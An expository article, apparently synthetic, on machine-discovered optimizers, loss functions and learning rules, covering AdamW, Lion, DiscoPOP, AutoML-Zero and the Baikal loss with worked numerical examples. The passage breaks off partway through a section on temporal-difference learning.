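# Machine-discovered optimizers, loss functions and training kernels

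## Which parts of training a machine can design, and how to judge the design

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it does some task well. People wrote most of the procedures for adjusting them. Since the 1990s researchers have also used automated search to find parts of these procedures, and since about 2020 some of the results have worked on models of practical size. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes Lion, an optimizer found by a search at Google. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write loss functions, one of which they named DiscoPOP. In both cases people made some of the choices and a machine made others, and telling them apart requires some knowledge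 of what happens in a training run.

### One training step

A language model, for example, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. In each training step, the model receives a batch of text and assigns a probability to each token that actually came next. The loss function turns those probabilities into one number, which training reduces. This number is usually the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

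The step next computes the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers for language models, Ranganath (2026) writes it as an update map, which computes the new weights from the old weights, the gradient, and a state carried over from earlier steps. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent, has no state. It multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights.

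Kernels are low-level routines, such as matrix multiplication, that a chip runs many times in each training step. A faster kernel that returns the same numbers shortens training without changing the resulting model. A new loss or optimizer generally produces a different model, which makes it much harder to judge.

### AdamW

Most of the searches for optimizers either start from AdamW or compare their results with it, and Ranganath still calls it the reference optimizer for language models. It has two layers. The inner one is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $m$, and a running average of the squared gradient, $v$:

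$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

Both averages start at zero, so early values come out too small. Adam corrects for that:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

AdamW then updates the weight $\theta$ with learning rate $\eta$ and a weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}.$$

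Kingma and Ba recommend $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $\eta = 0.001$ and a tiny $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ that prevents division by zero.

This example follows one weight through two steps, with those defaults and $\lambda = 0.01$, ignoring $\epsilon$. The weight starts at 2 and its first gradient is 0.5. Then $m = 0.05$ and $v = 0.00025$, which the correction turns into $\hat m = 0.5$ and $\hat v = 0.25$. The ratio $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 1, so the Adam part moves the weight down by 0.001. The decay subtracts another $0.001 \times 0.01 \times 2 = 0.00002$, leaving the weight at 1.99898.

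Suppose the second gradient is −0.1, which by itself would push the weight up. Then $m = 0.035$, $\hat m \approx 0.184$ and $\sqrt{\hat v} \approx 0.360$, so the ratio $\hat m / \sqrt{\hat v}$ is about 0.51. The weight therefore still goes down, by about half as much as in the first step, to about 1.9985. Stochastic gradient descent at the same learning rate would have lowered the weight by 0.0005 and then raised it by 0.0001.

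In this arithmetic, multiplying both gradients by 100 leaves the Adam part of each step unchanged, because the factor cancels in the ratio. The step is also never much larger than the learning rate, a rough bound that Kingma and Ba point out. It approaches that size when successive gradients agree and shrinks when they conflict.

The W stands for weight decay. Before Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, common implementations shrank weights by adding a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$, to the loss. In the example, the penalty changes the first gradient from 0.5 to 0.52, but the ratio is still exactly 1, so the first step is the same. More generally, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same $\sqrt{\hat v}$ as the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less than others. Loshchilov and Hutter applied the decay without this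 division. On image classification, they reported a 15% relative improvement in test error over Adam with the penalty.

The convention for $\lambda$ has changed, so its values may not be comparable across papers. Loshchilov and Hutter multiply the decay only by a schedule factor, while the later form above multiplies it by the learning rate. With a schedule factor of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 removes 1% of a weight per step in the original version and 0.001% in the later one. AdamW also has to store $m$ and $v$, which by Ranganath's count together take about 8 GB per billion weights at ordinary 32-bit precision. A rule that needs only one of them is worth having for the memory savings alone.

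### The loop around the loop

A person who wants a better optimizer thinks of one, trains something with it and looks at the result. An automated search does the last two of these many times over. The inner loop trains a model with one candidate component in place. Around it runs an outer loop, which proposes candidates, scores the models that come out and uses the scores to decide what to try next. The score is the candidate's fitness. Lu and colleagues write the whole thing, for loss functions, as a maximization of downstream performance, and the same form covers optimizers:

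$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \,\in\, \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,P(\theta_K(c))\,\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the search space, $\theta_K(c)$ denotes the weights after $K$ training steps with component $c$, and $P$ measures how good the finished model is. The expectation is over the random initial weights and the order of the data, which also affect the result. $P$ can be the training loss but is usually another measure, such as accuracy on images the model has not seen. A search for kernels can often skip the inner loop and time the routine directly.

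Every evaluation of $P$ requires a training run, so the outer loop has to run on proxy tasks, small training jobs that stand in for the real one. Chen and colleagues scored candidates on tasks that took one chip at most twenty minutes, whereas their target tasks were more than 10,000 times larger. One of their searches evaluated at least 20,000 programs. At twenty minutes each, 20,000 trials take about 280 chip-days. At 10,000 times the size, they would take over 7,000 chip-years.

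A search that selects hard on a proxy favors candidates whose scores overstate how well they will do on the real task. Some of this is luck. If 20,000 candidates were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the best score would still be about four standard deviations above the average. The rest is systematic, because short runs favor rules that start fast, even where a slower rule would finish ahead. Chen and colleagues call the result meta-overfitting, in which fitness on the proxy tasks keeps rising while results on larger tasks get worse. It is like ordinary overfitting, but to training tasks instead of training examples. The remedy is to check candidates on larger tasks that the search did not score, then test the winner on held-out tasks that played no part in the search.

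### Six decisions

"Designed by a machine" can mean a good deal or very little, depending on which of the following decisions the machine made.

1. The search space, that is, which candidates the search can express. Chen and colleagues picked the 45 mathematical functions that their candidate programs could call. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTScientist*, describe a group of language-model agents that can add operators to its own search language after repeated failures.
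2. The starting point. Chen and colleagues began from AdamW, and the last round of their search began from the best program that the earlier rounds had turned up.
3. The proposals. Loshchilov and Hutter thought of taking weight decay out of the division; GPT-4 wrote the roughly 100 candidate losses that Lu and colleagues tested.
4. The fitness. Lu and colleagues chose MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers. In OPTScientist a reviewer agent turns accuracy, novelty, memory use and other measurements into a selection score.
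5. The choice of winner. Lu and colleagues singled out DiscoPOP although five other discovered losses had higher MT-Bench scores, citing its performance on held-out tasks and its unusual properties. The OPTScientist loop returns whichever candidate does best in a long validation run, and keeps that apart from the best proxy score.
6. Simplification and adoption. The team behind *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project that trains Portuguese language models, adopted the hand-designed optimizer Muon alongside AdamW after a pilot on about 25 billion tokens. On the machine's side, the search software of Chen and colleagues deleted every statement that had no influence on a program's output.

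The machine entries are all weaker than the human ones because people set the terms under which the machines chose. People decided that the Lion search would restart from its own best program, and people wrote the rule by which OPTScientist names a winner. The OPTScientist agents can add only operators that are small combinations of existing ones, and they cannot change the compiler that checks them. The fitness entry is the weakest. The agent that weighs novelty against memory use applies criteria that Li and colleagues listed for it, and GPT-4 marked answers on MT-Bench but did not decide whether marked answers were the right thing to measure. The machines still made choices, but an account of those choices should include the terms that people set.

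### Design with an aim and luck that stuck

Goal-directed design here means making a change because of its expected effect on an aim. AdamW is a clear example. Loshchilov and Hutter saw that Adam's division by recent gradient size weakened the penalty for some weights, so they changed the update to shrink all weights at the same rate.

Chen and colleagues searched by mutation. Their software inserted a random statement into a program, deleted one, or altered an argument, and it made further copies of the programs that scored well. It did not predict the effect of any single change. Fitness still rose overall, much as breeding can improve a crop when the breeder knows nothing of genetics, so a good result is not evidence that it was predicted.

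Language models complicate this because they give reasons for the designs they propose. In OPTScientist, one agent writes a hypothesis, such as that normalizing the rows of a matrix will help, before another agent writes the candidate. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI agents, describes an agent that modified Muon over more than 40 experiments, changing exactly one thing in each, as the guide requires. The best version had about 5% better perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than Muon and about 8% better than AdamW, but it needed as much memory as AdamW, which is twice what Muon needs.

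When a language model changes one thing at a time and writes a reason for each change, the process looks more like design than random mutation does, and testing changes separately shows which one mattered. But a written reason is weak evidence of design, because the best of 40 experiments is partly a result of luck, and a fluent justification can accompany a change that worked for some other reason. Better evidence would be a prediction recorded before the run that is more specific than a higher score, such as that a certain quantity will shrink or that the gain will vanish on models without a certain feature. A comparison with random mutation on the same budget would also help. How far current systems meet this standard, and whether the language model or the search around it deserves the credit, is best settled case by case.

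### Three things "it optimizes" can mean

When a search finds a new optimizer, there are at least three good answers to the question of what it optimizes, and they may conflict.

One is the fitness measure the search used to select the component. Reading the outer loop's code is enough to determine it.

Another is the implied objective, the quantity that the component's updates can be shown to minimize, whatever the search selected for. For a loss function this is nearly immediate, since the formula is the objective, although it may take some work to see what the formula rewards. For an optimizer it takes a derivation, and the derivation takes assumptions. Loshchilov and Hutter give one for weight decay. If the divisor for weight $i$ stayed fixed at some value $s_i$, then decaying the weights outside the division would produce exactly the same steps as adding a penalty to the loss. In the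 version where the learning rate multiplies the decay, that penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i\,\theta_i^2,$$

so that weights with a history of large gradients pay more for being large. In real AdamW the divisor changes at every step, and Loshchilov and Hutter offer the result as intuition only. Some update rules have no implied objective at all. A rule that moves two weights round and round in a circle is not minimizing anything.

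A component can also be judged by what the trained model does well or badly compared with a model trained using a different component. Only experiments can settle this, preferably on held-out tasks. The better model may not have the lower loss. Chen and colleagues found that an image model trained with Lion had a higher training error than the same model trained with AdamW, but was about 2 percentage points more accurate on new images.

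An invented example pulls all three apart. A search looks for an optimizer for image classifiers and scores each candidate by its accuracy on new images after ten minutes of training on a small set of photographs, with equally many in every category. The winner is gradient descent with one extra term:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(g + \kappa\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)\big).$$

The extra term pulls every weight towards zero at a constant speed. This helped on the small set because it removed weights that had fitted noise. Since $\kappa\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)$ is the slope of $\kappa|\theta|$, the rule descends the loss plus $\kappa$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, even though no candidate was scored on the size of its weights.

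A company then uses the optimizer for a large classifier in which some categories are rare. One weight serves a common category, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, and another serves a category that appears 2% as often, with loss $0.01(\theta-1)^2$. Without the extra term, both would settle at 1. With $\kappa = 0.05$, the common weight settles at 0.95. The rare one goes to 0 and stays there, because at 0 the loss pulls it upward with a force of only 0.02, while the extra term can hold it down with a force of up to 0.05. The model no longer recognizes the rare category, yet its overall accuracy hardly changes. Engineers could correctly say that this optimizer optimizes accuracy on small photo sets, the loss plus a penalty on weight size, or the common categories at the expense of the rare ones, but the company could have learned of the problem only from the last description.

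### Code and network weights

The objective implied by the invented rule could be worked out because the rule is one line of mathematics. A search can also produce a learned optimizer, in which the update rule is itself a small neural network that takes in gradients and puts out weight changes. The network has a few thousand weights of its own, sometimes far more. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, trained one in 4.5 GPU-hours on images of 8 by 8 pixels and then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, and the training was stable. VeLO, an earlier learned optimizer, had taken 4,000 TPU-months to train and had failed to carry over to tasks beyond 600 million weights. People still control parts of the newer rule, since the user of Celo2 sets the learning rate and the network's output passes through a normalization that people devised. But a learned optimizer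 has no explicit term from which a reader could work back to an objective. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared such networks with code written by a language model. By their own subjective rating, the networks were "almost completely uninterpretable" and the code was highly readable, partly because the language model explained its proposals as it made them. However, on an optimizer with many unusual inputs, the code failed badly and the network kept working. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which concerns the code that surrounds a language model and not its training, adds that readers can inspect code for overfitting, such as a brittle chain of special cases. Inspection helps less with optimizers. One program from the search that led to Lion contained the constant 1.109, and a reader can't tell from the code whether that number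 suits training in general or only the proxy tasks.

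## From evolved learning rules to AutoML-Zero, 1994 to 2020

Early searches for learning rules fixed the rule's form in advance and optimized only its coefficients. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994), in *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule*, also searched over the form. They used genetic programming, which evolves formulas stored as trees, with inputs at the leaves and arithmetic operations at the other nodes. On their classification tasks, the best evolved rule outperformed backpropagation, the standard method, which computes the gradient by passing the error backward from the output, layer by layer.

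William Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming describes the winner as similar to backpropagation, but with the derivative cubed. This is the derivative of the activation function, which turns a neuron's summed input into its output. For a logistic neuron, whose output lies between 0 and 1, the derivative is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 and 0.09 at an output of 0.9. Cubing raises the ratio between these values from about 3 to about 21, so the rule would mostly change the weights of neurons whose outputs are near the middle of their range.

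The search by Bengio and colleagues could not change the network. Radi and Poli pointed out in *Evolutionary Discovery of Learning Rules for Feedforward Neural Networks* that its only inputs were the sending neuron's output, the receiving neuron's error and the derivative, which are the quantities backpropagation uses. They also objected that Bengio and colleagues had tested the rule on one very specific problem. Radi and Poli's search had a wider choice of inputs and scored each rule by how often a network learned the exclusive-or function with it in 20 attempts. A run took ten days on average, although the network had only five neurons.

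### Neural Optimizer Search

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, had a neural network, the controller, write the formulas. For each node of a small tree the controller picked two operands, a function to apply to each, and an operation to combine the results:

$$\Delta w = \lambda \cdot b\big(u_1(op_1),\, u_2(op_2)\big).$$

The result could become an operand of the next node, up to a depth of four. Each finished formula was then used to train a small image classifier for five passes over CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and the classifier's accuracy on 5,000 other images was the reward. Reinforcement learning made the choices that led to high rewards more likely. A trial took under ten minutes, and a search typically converged within a day on 100 processors.

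Many of the sampled formulas contained $\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(m)$, which is 1 when the gradient and its running average agree and −1 when they conflict. Bello and colleagues named two families after it:

$$\text{PowerSign: } e^{\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)}\, g \qquad\qquad \text{AddSign: } \big(1+\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\big)\, g.$$

The weight in the AdamW example has gradients of 0.5 and then −0.1. The running average of the gradients is positive both times, so AddSign doubles the first step of gradient descent and skips the second. PowerSign multiplies the first step by 2.72 and the second by 0.37. Its second step raises the weight slightly, whereas Adam would still have lowered it.

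The rules did fairly well on larger models. PowerSign raised an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 73.5% with RMSProp, a relative of Adam, to 73.9%. It also raised a translation system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 24.5 with Adam to 25.0. On a small language model, Adam did better, with a perplexity of 63.3 against 64.8 for PowerSign.

The controller could not alter the network, its loss or how the gradient was computed. The running averages it was given had decay rates fixed at 0.9 and 0.999, so, as Chen and colleagues later noted, it could not change how the optimizer tracks momentum, the running average of the gradient. The list of operands also included the complete Adam and RMSProp updates.

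### Programs made of school mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) at Google searched for a whole learning algorithm: the model, its initial weights and the rule for changing them. They did not supply a network or a gradient.

A candidate is a program that acts on a small memory of numbered scalars, vectors and matrices, all zero at the start. Its three functions are Setup, Predict and Learn. Setup runs once. Then, for each training example, a fixed loop places the input features in memory and runs Predict, which must write its answer to a set address. For two-class tasks, the loop passes that answer through a sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. It then places the correct label in memory and runs Learn. After training, the loop runs only Predict on new examples and measures the program's performance. The program's fitness is its median performance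 over several tasks.

Each line of a program applies one of 65 operations to addresses or constants. Real and colleagues chose operations that a school might teach before calculus, covering arithmetic, trigonometry, vectors and matrices, averages and random numbers. They left out derivatives and every machine-learning concept, so a program that trains by gradient descent has to contain its own code for the gradient.

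### The search

In the main experiments, every program in the first population is empty. Each cycle draws ten programs at random and copies the best one, a procedure known as tournament selection. The search usually mutates the copy, then adds it to the population and removes the oldest program, however good it is.

A mutation inserts a random instruction, deletes an instruction, rewrites an entire function at random, or changes one argument of an instruction, such as an address or a constant. Deletion is twice as likely as insertion, which keeps programs from growing unnecessarily.

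Many mutations change the text of a program but not its behaviour, for example by writing to an address that nothing reads. *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (2023) shows two AutoML-Zero programs that perform the same regression, one padded with ineffective operations. To avoid rescoring duplicates, AutoML-Zero runs each new program for ten training steps and ten validation steps and turns the 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If that fingerprint is already stored, it reuses the old score. The duplicate stays in the population because its next mutation may have a different effect. This check made the search about four times faster.

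Other additions were an early stop for weak programs, an exchange of programs between processes, and a second set of tasks with handwritten digits for half of the processes. In a simplified test with 1,000 processes, 53% of searches with all four additions found a program better than a plain neural network, while none of the 30 searches without them did. With ten processes, no search succeeded, even with all four. The method also relied on a large amount of computing. Because the tasks were tiny, each processor core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second.

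It needed that speed because good programs are rare. Real and colleagues estimated how rare by generating programs at random. On data from a linear formula, about one in $10^7$ did better than a hand-written linear model trained by gradient descent, even after they had limited the operations to the necessary ones and fixed the length of each function. They report that the share can be as low as one in $10^{12}$ even on trivial tasks. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear data, and its lead grew with difficulty. In searches for network architectures, by contrast, random sampling often comes close to more sophisticated methods, because people have already filled the search space with good candidates.

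### Gradient descent, nearly

For the first nonlinear test, Real and colleagues generated data with "teacher" networks, which have two layers and random weights, and searched for a program that reproduces the teacher's outputs. With a single teacher, the search found the teacher's formula and wrote its weights into the program as constants. With up to 100 teachers, constants no longer work because each teacher has different weights, and the best program learned the weights from the examples.

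The table goes through the program's 14 lines in order, using an invented example with two input features $x = (1, 2)$, one hidden neuron and a correct label $y = 1$. The example uses rounder values than the ones Setup assigns.

| Function | Instruction | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | fill the first-layer weights $W$ with random numbers around $10^{-8}$ in size | $(0.5,\ 0.75)$ |
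| Setup | set the learning rate $\eta$ to 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Setup | fill the second-layer weights $u$ with random numbers around −0.03 | 0.4 |
| Predict | $h = Wx$ | 2 |
| Predict | $a = \max(0, h)$ | 2 |
| Predict | $\hat y = u \cdot a$ | 0.8 |
| Learn | $k = 1$ where $h$ is positive, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Learn | $e = y - \hat y$ | 0.2 |
| Learn | $s = \eta e$ | 0.02 |
| Learn | $d = s k$ | 0.02 |
| Learn | $q = d u$ (entry by entry) | 0.008 |
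| Learn | $D = q x^{\mathsf T}$ | $(0.008,\ 0.016)$ |
| Learn | add $D$ to $W$ | $(0.508,\ 0.766)$ |
| Learn | add $d$ to $u$ | 0.42 |

On the same example the program now predicts 0.857 instead of 0.8. Differentiating the squared error $\frac12 (y-\hat y)^2$ by hand shows that the correct step for $W$ is $\eta\, e\,(k u)\,x^{\mathsf T}$. The program computes exactly this, in four separate instructions whose order no one specified. The correct step for $u$ is $\eta\, e\, a$, which is 0.04 here. The program adds 0.02 because it reuses $k$, which records only whether the neuron is active, in place of the neuron's output $a$.

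Because $a$ is never negative, a small enough step with the shortcut still lowers the error on the current example. In effect, the program divides the gradient for each second-layer weight by the activity of its neuron. This may have helped at the start, when the first-layer weights are about $10^{-8}$ and the correct step for $u$ would be almost zero. But the divisor changes from one example to the next, so when no weights fit all the examples, the average step may not lower the average error.

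The search was also easier because people had limited it to operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent and had fixed the number of instructions in each function. Radi and Poli's criticism of the 1994 search also applies here, although this search had to assemble the network as well as the learning rule.

### Telling photographs apart

Real and colleagues then allowed the long list of operations and dropped the fixed lengths. Each task was to tell two of the ten CIFAR-10 categories apart, such as cats and trucks. They used 36 of the 45 possible pairs for the search and the other nine to choose among the results. To reduce the computation per trial, they used a random matrix to reduce each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. The search ran on 10,000 processor cores.

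In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program did better on the nine unused pairs than a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. Real and colleagues took the best of the 20, retuned its constants for full-size images, and spent as much computing on tuning the baselines as they had on finding and tuning the program. They also trained the program on pairs of categories from SVHN (photographs of house numbers), shrunken ImageNet and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes). The table gives accuracy in percent.

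| Source of the two-class tasks | Linear model | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65 | 82.22 | 84.06 |
| SVHN | 59.58 | 85.14 | 88.12 |
| ImageNet, shrunken | 76.44 | 78.44 | 80.78 |
| Fashion MNIST | 97.90 | 98.21 | 98.60 |

The gains are consistent, but the baselines are weak. In 2017, Bello and colleagues reported about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with all ten categories, using a large convolutional network. The AutoML-Zero search space could not express convolution.

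The program makes two noisy copies of the input, $a = x + r$ and $b = x - r$ with $r$ random, and scores the image by $a^{\mathsf T} W b$. This multiplies pairs of input features, whereas a linear model only adds them up. The Learn function divides its step by a measure of the inputs' size. Real and colleagues describe this as normalizing the gradient, but the divisor in the raw code doesn't include the error, so a larger error still gives a larger step.

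The program also keeps a running sum of all the weights it has had, a technique related to weight averaging. After each prediction, Predict replaces the current weights with the sum, and Learn restores the current weights. The swap has no effect during training, when the two functions alternate. During validation the fixed loop never runs Learn, so the sum stays in place for later predictions. Real and colleagues removed each of these features in turn and retuned the rest. Accuracy fell by 4.11 points without the weight sum, 1.46 without the multiplications, 1.20 without the division, and 0.16 without the noise.

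### Scarce data and short training

In another set of experiments, Real and colleagues started the search from the rediscovered network instead of empty programs and varied the tasks. They repeated each condition 30 times alongside a control, which makes these the best-controlled results in the work.

With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs produced a program that adds random noise to the inputs of its hidden neurons, but none did with 800 examples. The noise is a response to scarce data and resembles dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random neurons during training.

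With 800 examples and 10 passes over them, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrinks during training, which people also commonly use. With 100 passes, 3 of 30 runs did. One of the evolved programs replaces its learning rate with its own arctangent after every example. The arctangent of a positive number is slightly smaller than the number, so a rate that starts at 0.37 falls to about 0.12 after 100 examples and 0.014 after all 8,000 steps.

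When the task had ten categories instead of two, 24 of 30 runs computed the learning rate from the average of the weight matrix, and none of the 30 controls did. Real and colleagues say they do not know why this helps.

Mutation had no information about the number of examples, so neither the noise nor the shrinking learning rate counts as goal-directed design. But the controls show that the conditions, not just luck, determined which changes survived.

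### What people supplied, and what the programs optimize

Real and colleagues tried to remove as much human design as they could, but they still chose the tasks, the method of shrinking the images, the 65 operations, the division into three functions, the sigmoid and the score. Their loop handles one example at a time, so no program could compute a statistic over a batch. This rules out batch normalization, a widely used technique. They also wrote the rule that picked the winning program by its score on the nine unused pairs of categories.

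People did much of the work after the search as well. Software deleted instructions with no influence on the prediction, but Real and colleagues had to work out what the rest did. They looked for pieces of code that recurred in separate runs, removed them to see whether accuracy fell, and inserted them into simpler programs to see whether it rose. They also had to repair some programs by hand. In one case of meta-overfitting, a program set its learning rate to the length of a certain vector, which happened to be a good value on the small tasks. On full-size images the length changes and accuracy can collapse, so they replaced the expression with a tunable constant. The search produced the content of the three functions, which includes the model, its starting weights, the learning rule and the learning rate.

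The search never gave Learn an objective to descend. Learn received a prediction and a label, and the program received a score at the end. In the image experiments the score was accuracy, which has no useful slope because a small change in a weight usually changes no answers. Even so, the winning program takes steps proportional to $(y-p)\,a b^{\mathsf T}$, where $p$ is the prediction after the sigmoid. Apart from some rescaling, this is the downhill direction of the negative log probability the program gives to the correct label, the same loss that language models use.

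That objective comes partly from the sigmoid that people put in the loop. Without it, the same instructions would descend the squared error of the raw score. Neither objective fully describes the finished classifier, because the classifier labels new images using the sum of the weights over training, while Learn updates the current weights.

### Why later searches used larger pieces

Few later searches attempted as much as AutoML-Zero. Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023) came closest in *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*. They used the method to evolve control programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot from falling when a leg suddenly failed, which two common neural-network methods could not do. Other searches kept the small operations but had a narrower target. *AutoLoss-Zero* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2021), for example, searched for loss functions. *Primer* (2021)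 also had a narrower target, and it used larger operations. Its candidates are programs built from operations in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and they specify only the architecture of a language model.

The reason is mostly the computing time each trial takes. AutoML-Zero could search a space where one program in $10^{12}$ works because it tested thousands per second, which it could do only on tasks that Chen and colleagues call "toy tasks". A trial in their own search for Lion could take twenty minutes, and at that rate $10^{12}$ trials would need about 38 million chip-years. Chen and colleagues kept the evolutionary method of AutoML-Zero but supplied the gradient and functions that act on whole arrays. Real and colleagues had suggested adding loops or function calls to their search space, since it could build a deep network only by discovering each layer separately.

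*AutoSOTA* (2026) describes a system that tries to improve on published AI models. It argues that traditional AutoML cannot invent new algorithmic structures because it searches a closed list of parts. This criticism is fair to most architecture searches but not to AutoML-Zero, which assembled a learning rule from operations that were not themselves learning rules. The AutoSOTA system searches the entire source code of an existing state-of-the-art project. That space is at least as open as AutoML-Zero's, but the search starts from a program that already works.

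## Searches for loss functions and reinforcement-learning update rules, 2018 to 2025

A search for an optimizer can compare candidates by how low they get the training loss, because people have already chosen the loss function. A search for a loss function needs a measure other than the candidate loss itself, such as accuracy on new images or points in a game. Otherwise, a candidate that returned zero for every prediction would get a perfect score, even though the network would learn nothing from it.

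Evaluation measures seldom have a useful gradient, so networks do not train on them directly. A loss search looks for a function that has a useful gradient and that raises the evaluation measure when training minimizes the function. Many formulas may do this while differing in their other effects on the model. The choice of loss also affects training more deeply than the choice of optimizer, because the loss determines the gradient's direction and the optimizer only determines how the gradient is used.

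### Baikal, a loss that penalizes confidence

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*, evolved losses for image classification as formula trees. The leaves were 1, −1, the correct label $x_i$ for class $i$ (1 for the right class, 0 for the others) and the network's output $y_i$ for that class. The other nodes were the four arithmetic operations, logarithm, square and square root. The search kept a population of 80 formulas, starting with small random trees. In each generation it carried over the six best and picked parents from the population, with fitter formulas more likely to be chosen. It usually swapped random branches between the parents, and it also mutated a few nodes.

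Fitness was accuracy on validation images after 2,000 steps of training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A full training run took 20,000 steps. One run of the search produced a formula that Gonzalez and Miikkulainen named Baikal, because its plot resembles the bed of the lake:

$$L_{\text{Baikal}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left(\log y_i - \frac{x_i}{y_i}\right), \qquad L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i \log y_i.$$

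Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is the negative log probability of the correct answer. The table compares the two losses for a problem with two classes, leaving out the factor $1/n$.

| Output for the correct class | Cross-entropy | Baikal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 12.41 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 4.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 3.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.63 |

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's output approaches 1, whereas Baikal reaches a minimum and then rises. This is because Baikal's logarithm covers every class, and $-\log y_i$ grows without limit as a wrong class's output approaches 0. With two classes, setting the slope to zero gives $2y^2 = 1$, so the minimum is at $y = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. With ten classes, the same calculation gives $1/\sqrt{10}$. A network that minimized Baikal perfectly on MNIST would therefore give the correct digit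 about 0.32 and each of the others about 0.08. It would still classify every image correctly, since the correct digit would have the highest output, but its outputs would not be reliable as probabilities.

The fitness measure did not depend on confidence, so an output of 0.51 for the right class counted the same as 0.99. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen later found that the formula discourages overconfident predictions, and they argue that this reduces overfitting. The outputs of their trained networks had shifted away from 0 and 1, in nearly the same pattern that an earlier, hand-designed confidence penalty produces. The formula's advantage over cross-entropy also grew as they shrank the training set.

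Step size may explain part of the gain. At the start of training, a ten-class network gives each class a probability of about 0.1. By the formulas above, Baikal then pushes up the correct class's raw score ten times as hard as cross-entropy does, and the MNIST networks trained at a learning rate of 0.01. A search that scores candidates after 2,000 steps would favor any loss that lengthens the first steps. A second stage of the search tuned the formula's coefficients. The tuned version beat cross-entropy by 2.0 points on validation images after 2,000 steps and by 0.5 points on test images after 20,000 steps (99.47% against 98.99%). The original Baikal scored 99.33% on the test images. It also beat cross-entropy on the color photographs of CIFAR-10, which the search did not use, and its lead was again largest in short runs. Retuning the learning rate separately for each loss would show how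 much of the gain comes from discouraging confidence.

Baikal can also amplify labeling errors, an effect that would not show up on a clean data set like MNIST. If a photograph has the wrong label and the network rightly gives that label a probability of only 1%, Baikal pushes the network towards it about 100 times as hard as cross-entropy does.

Other searches for classification losses restricted the formulas or reduced the computation needed for trials. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes losses written as Taylor polynomials, in which people fix the degree and the search sets only the coefficients. It also describes genetic programming that rejects unpromising formulas early and recognizes formulas with equivalent gradients. It criticizes these methods as suited to only a narrow range of tasks and models.

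### Temporal-difference learning, found again

Image classifiers learn from examples labeled with the right answer, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent chooses actions in an environment such as a game and receives only rewards, often long after the actions that earned them. Many methods therefore train a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

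Temporal-difference learning trains these estimates on one another. Suppose an agent in a maze estimates that going left is worth 5. It goes left, receives a reward of 1, and finds itself where its best next action has an estimated value of 4. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, which makes later rewards count for less, the new evidence says that going left was worth $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. The difference between the old estimate and this target is $\delta = 0.4$, and the loss is $\delta^2 = 0.16$. DQN, a well-known method from 2013, does this with a neural network and takes the value of the next state from a separate target network, which it holds fixed during the update:

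$$L_{\text{DQN}} = \delta^2, \qquad \delta = Q(s_t,a_t) - Y_t, \qquad Y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_a Q_{\text{targ}}(s_{t+1},a).$$

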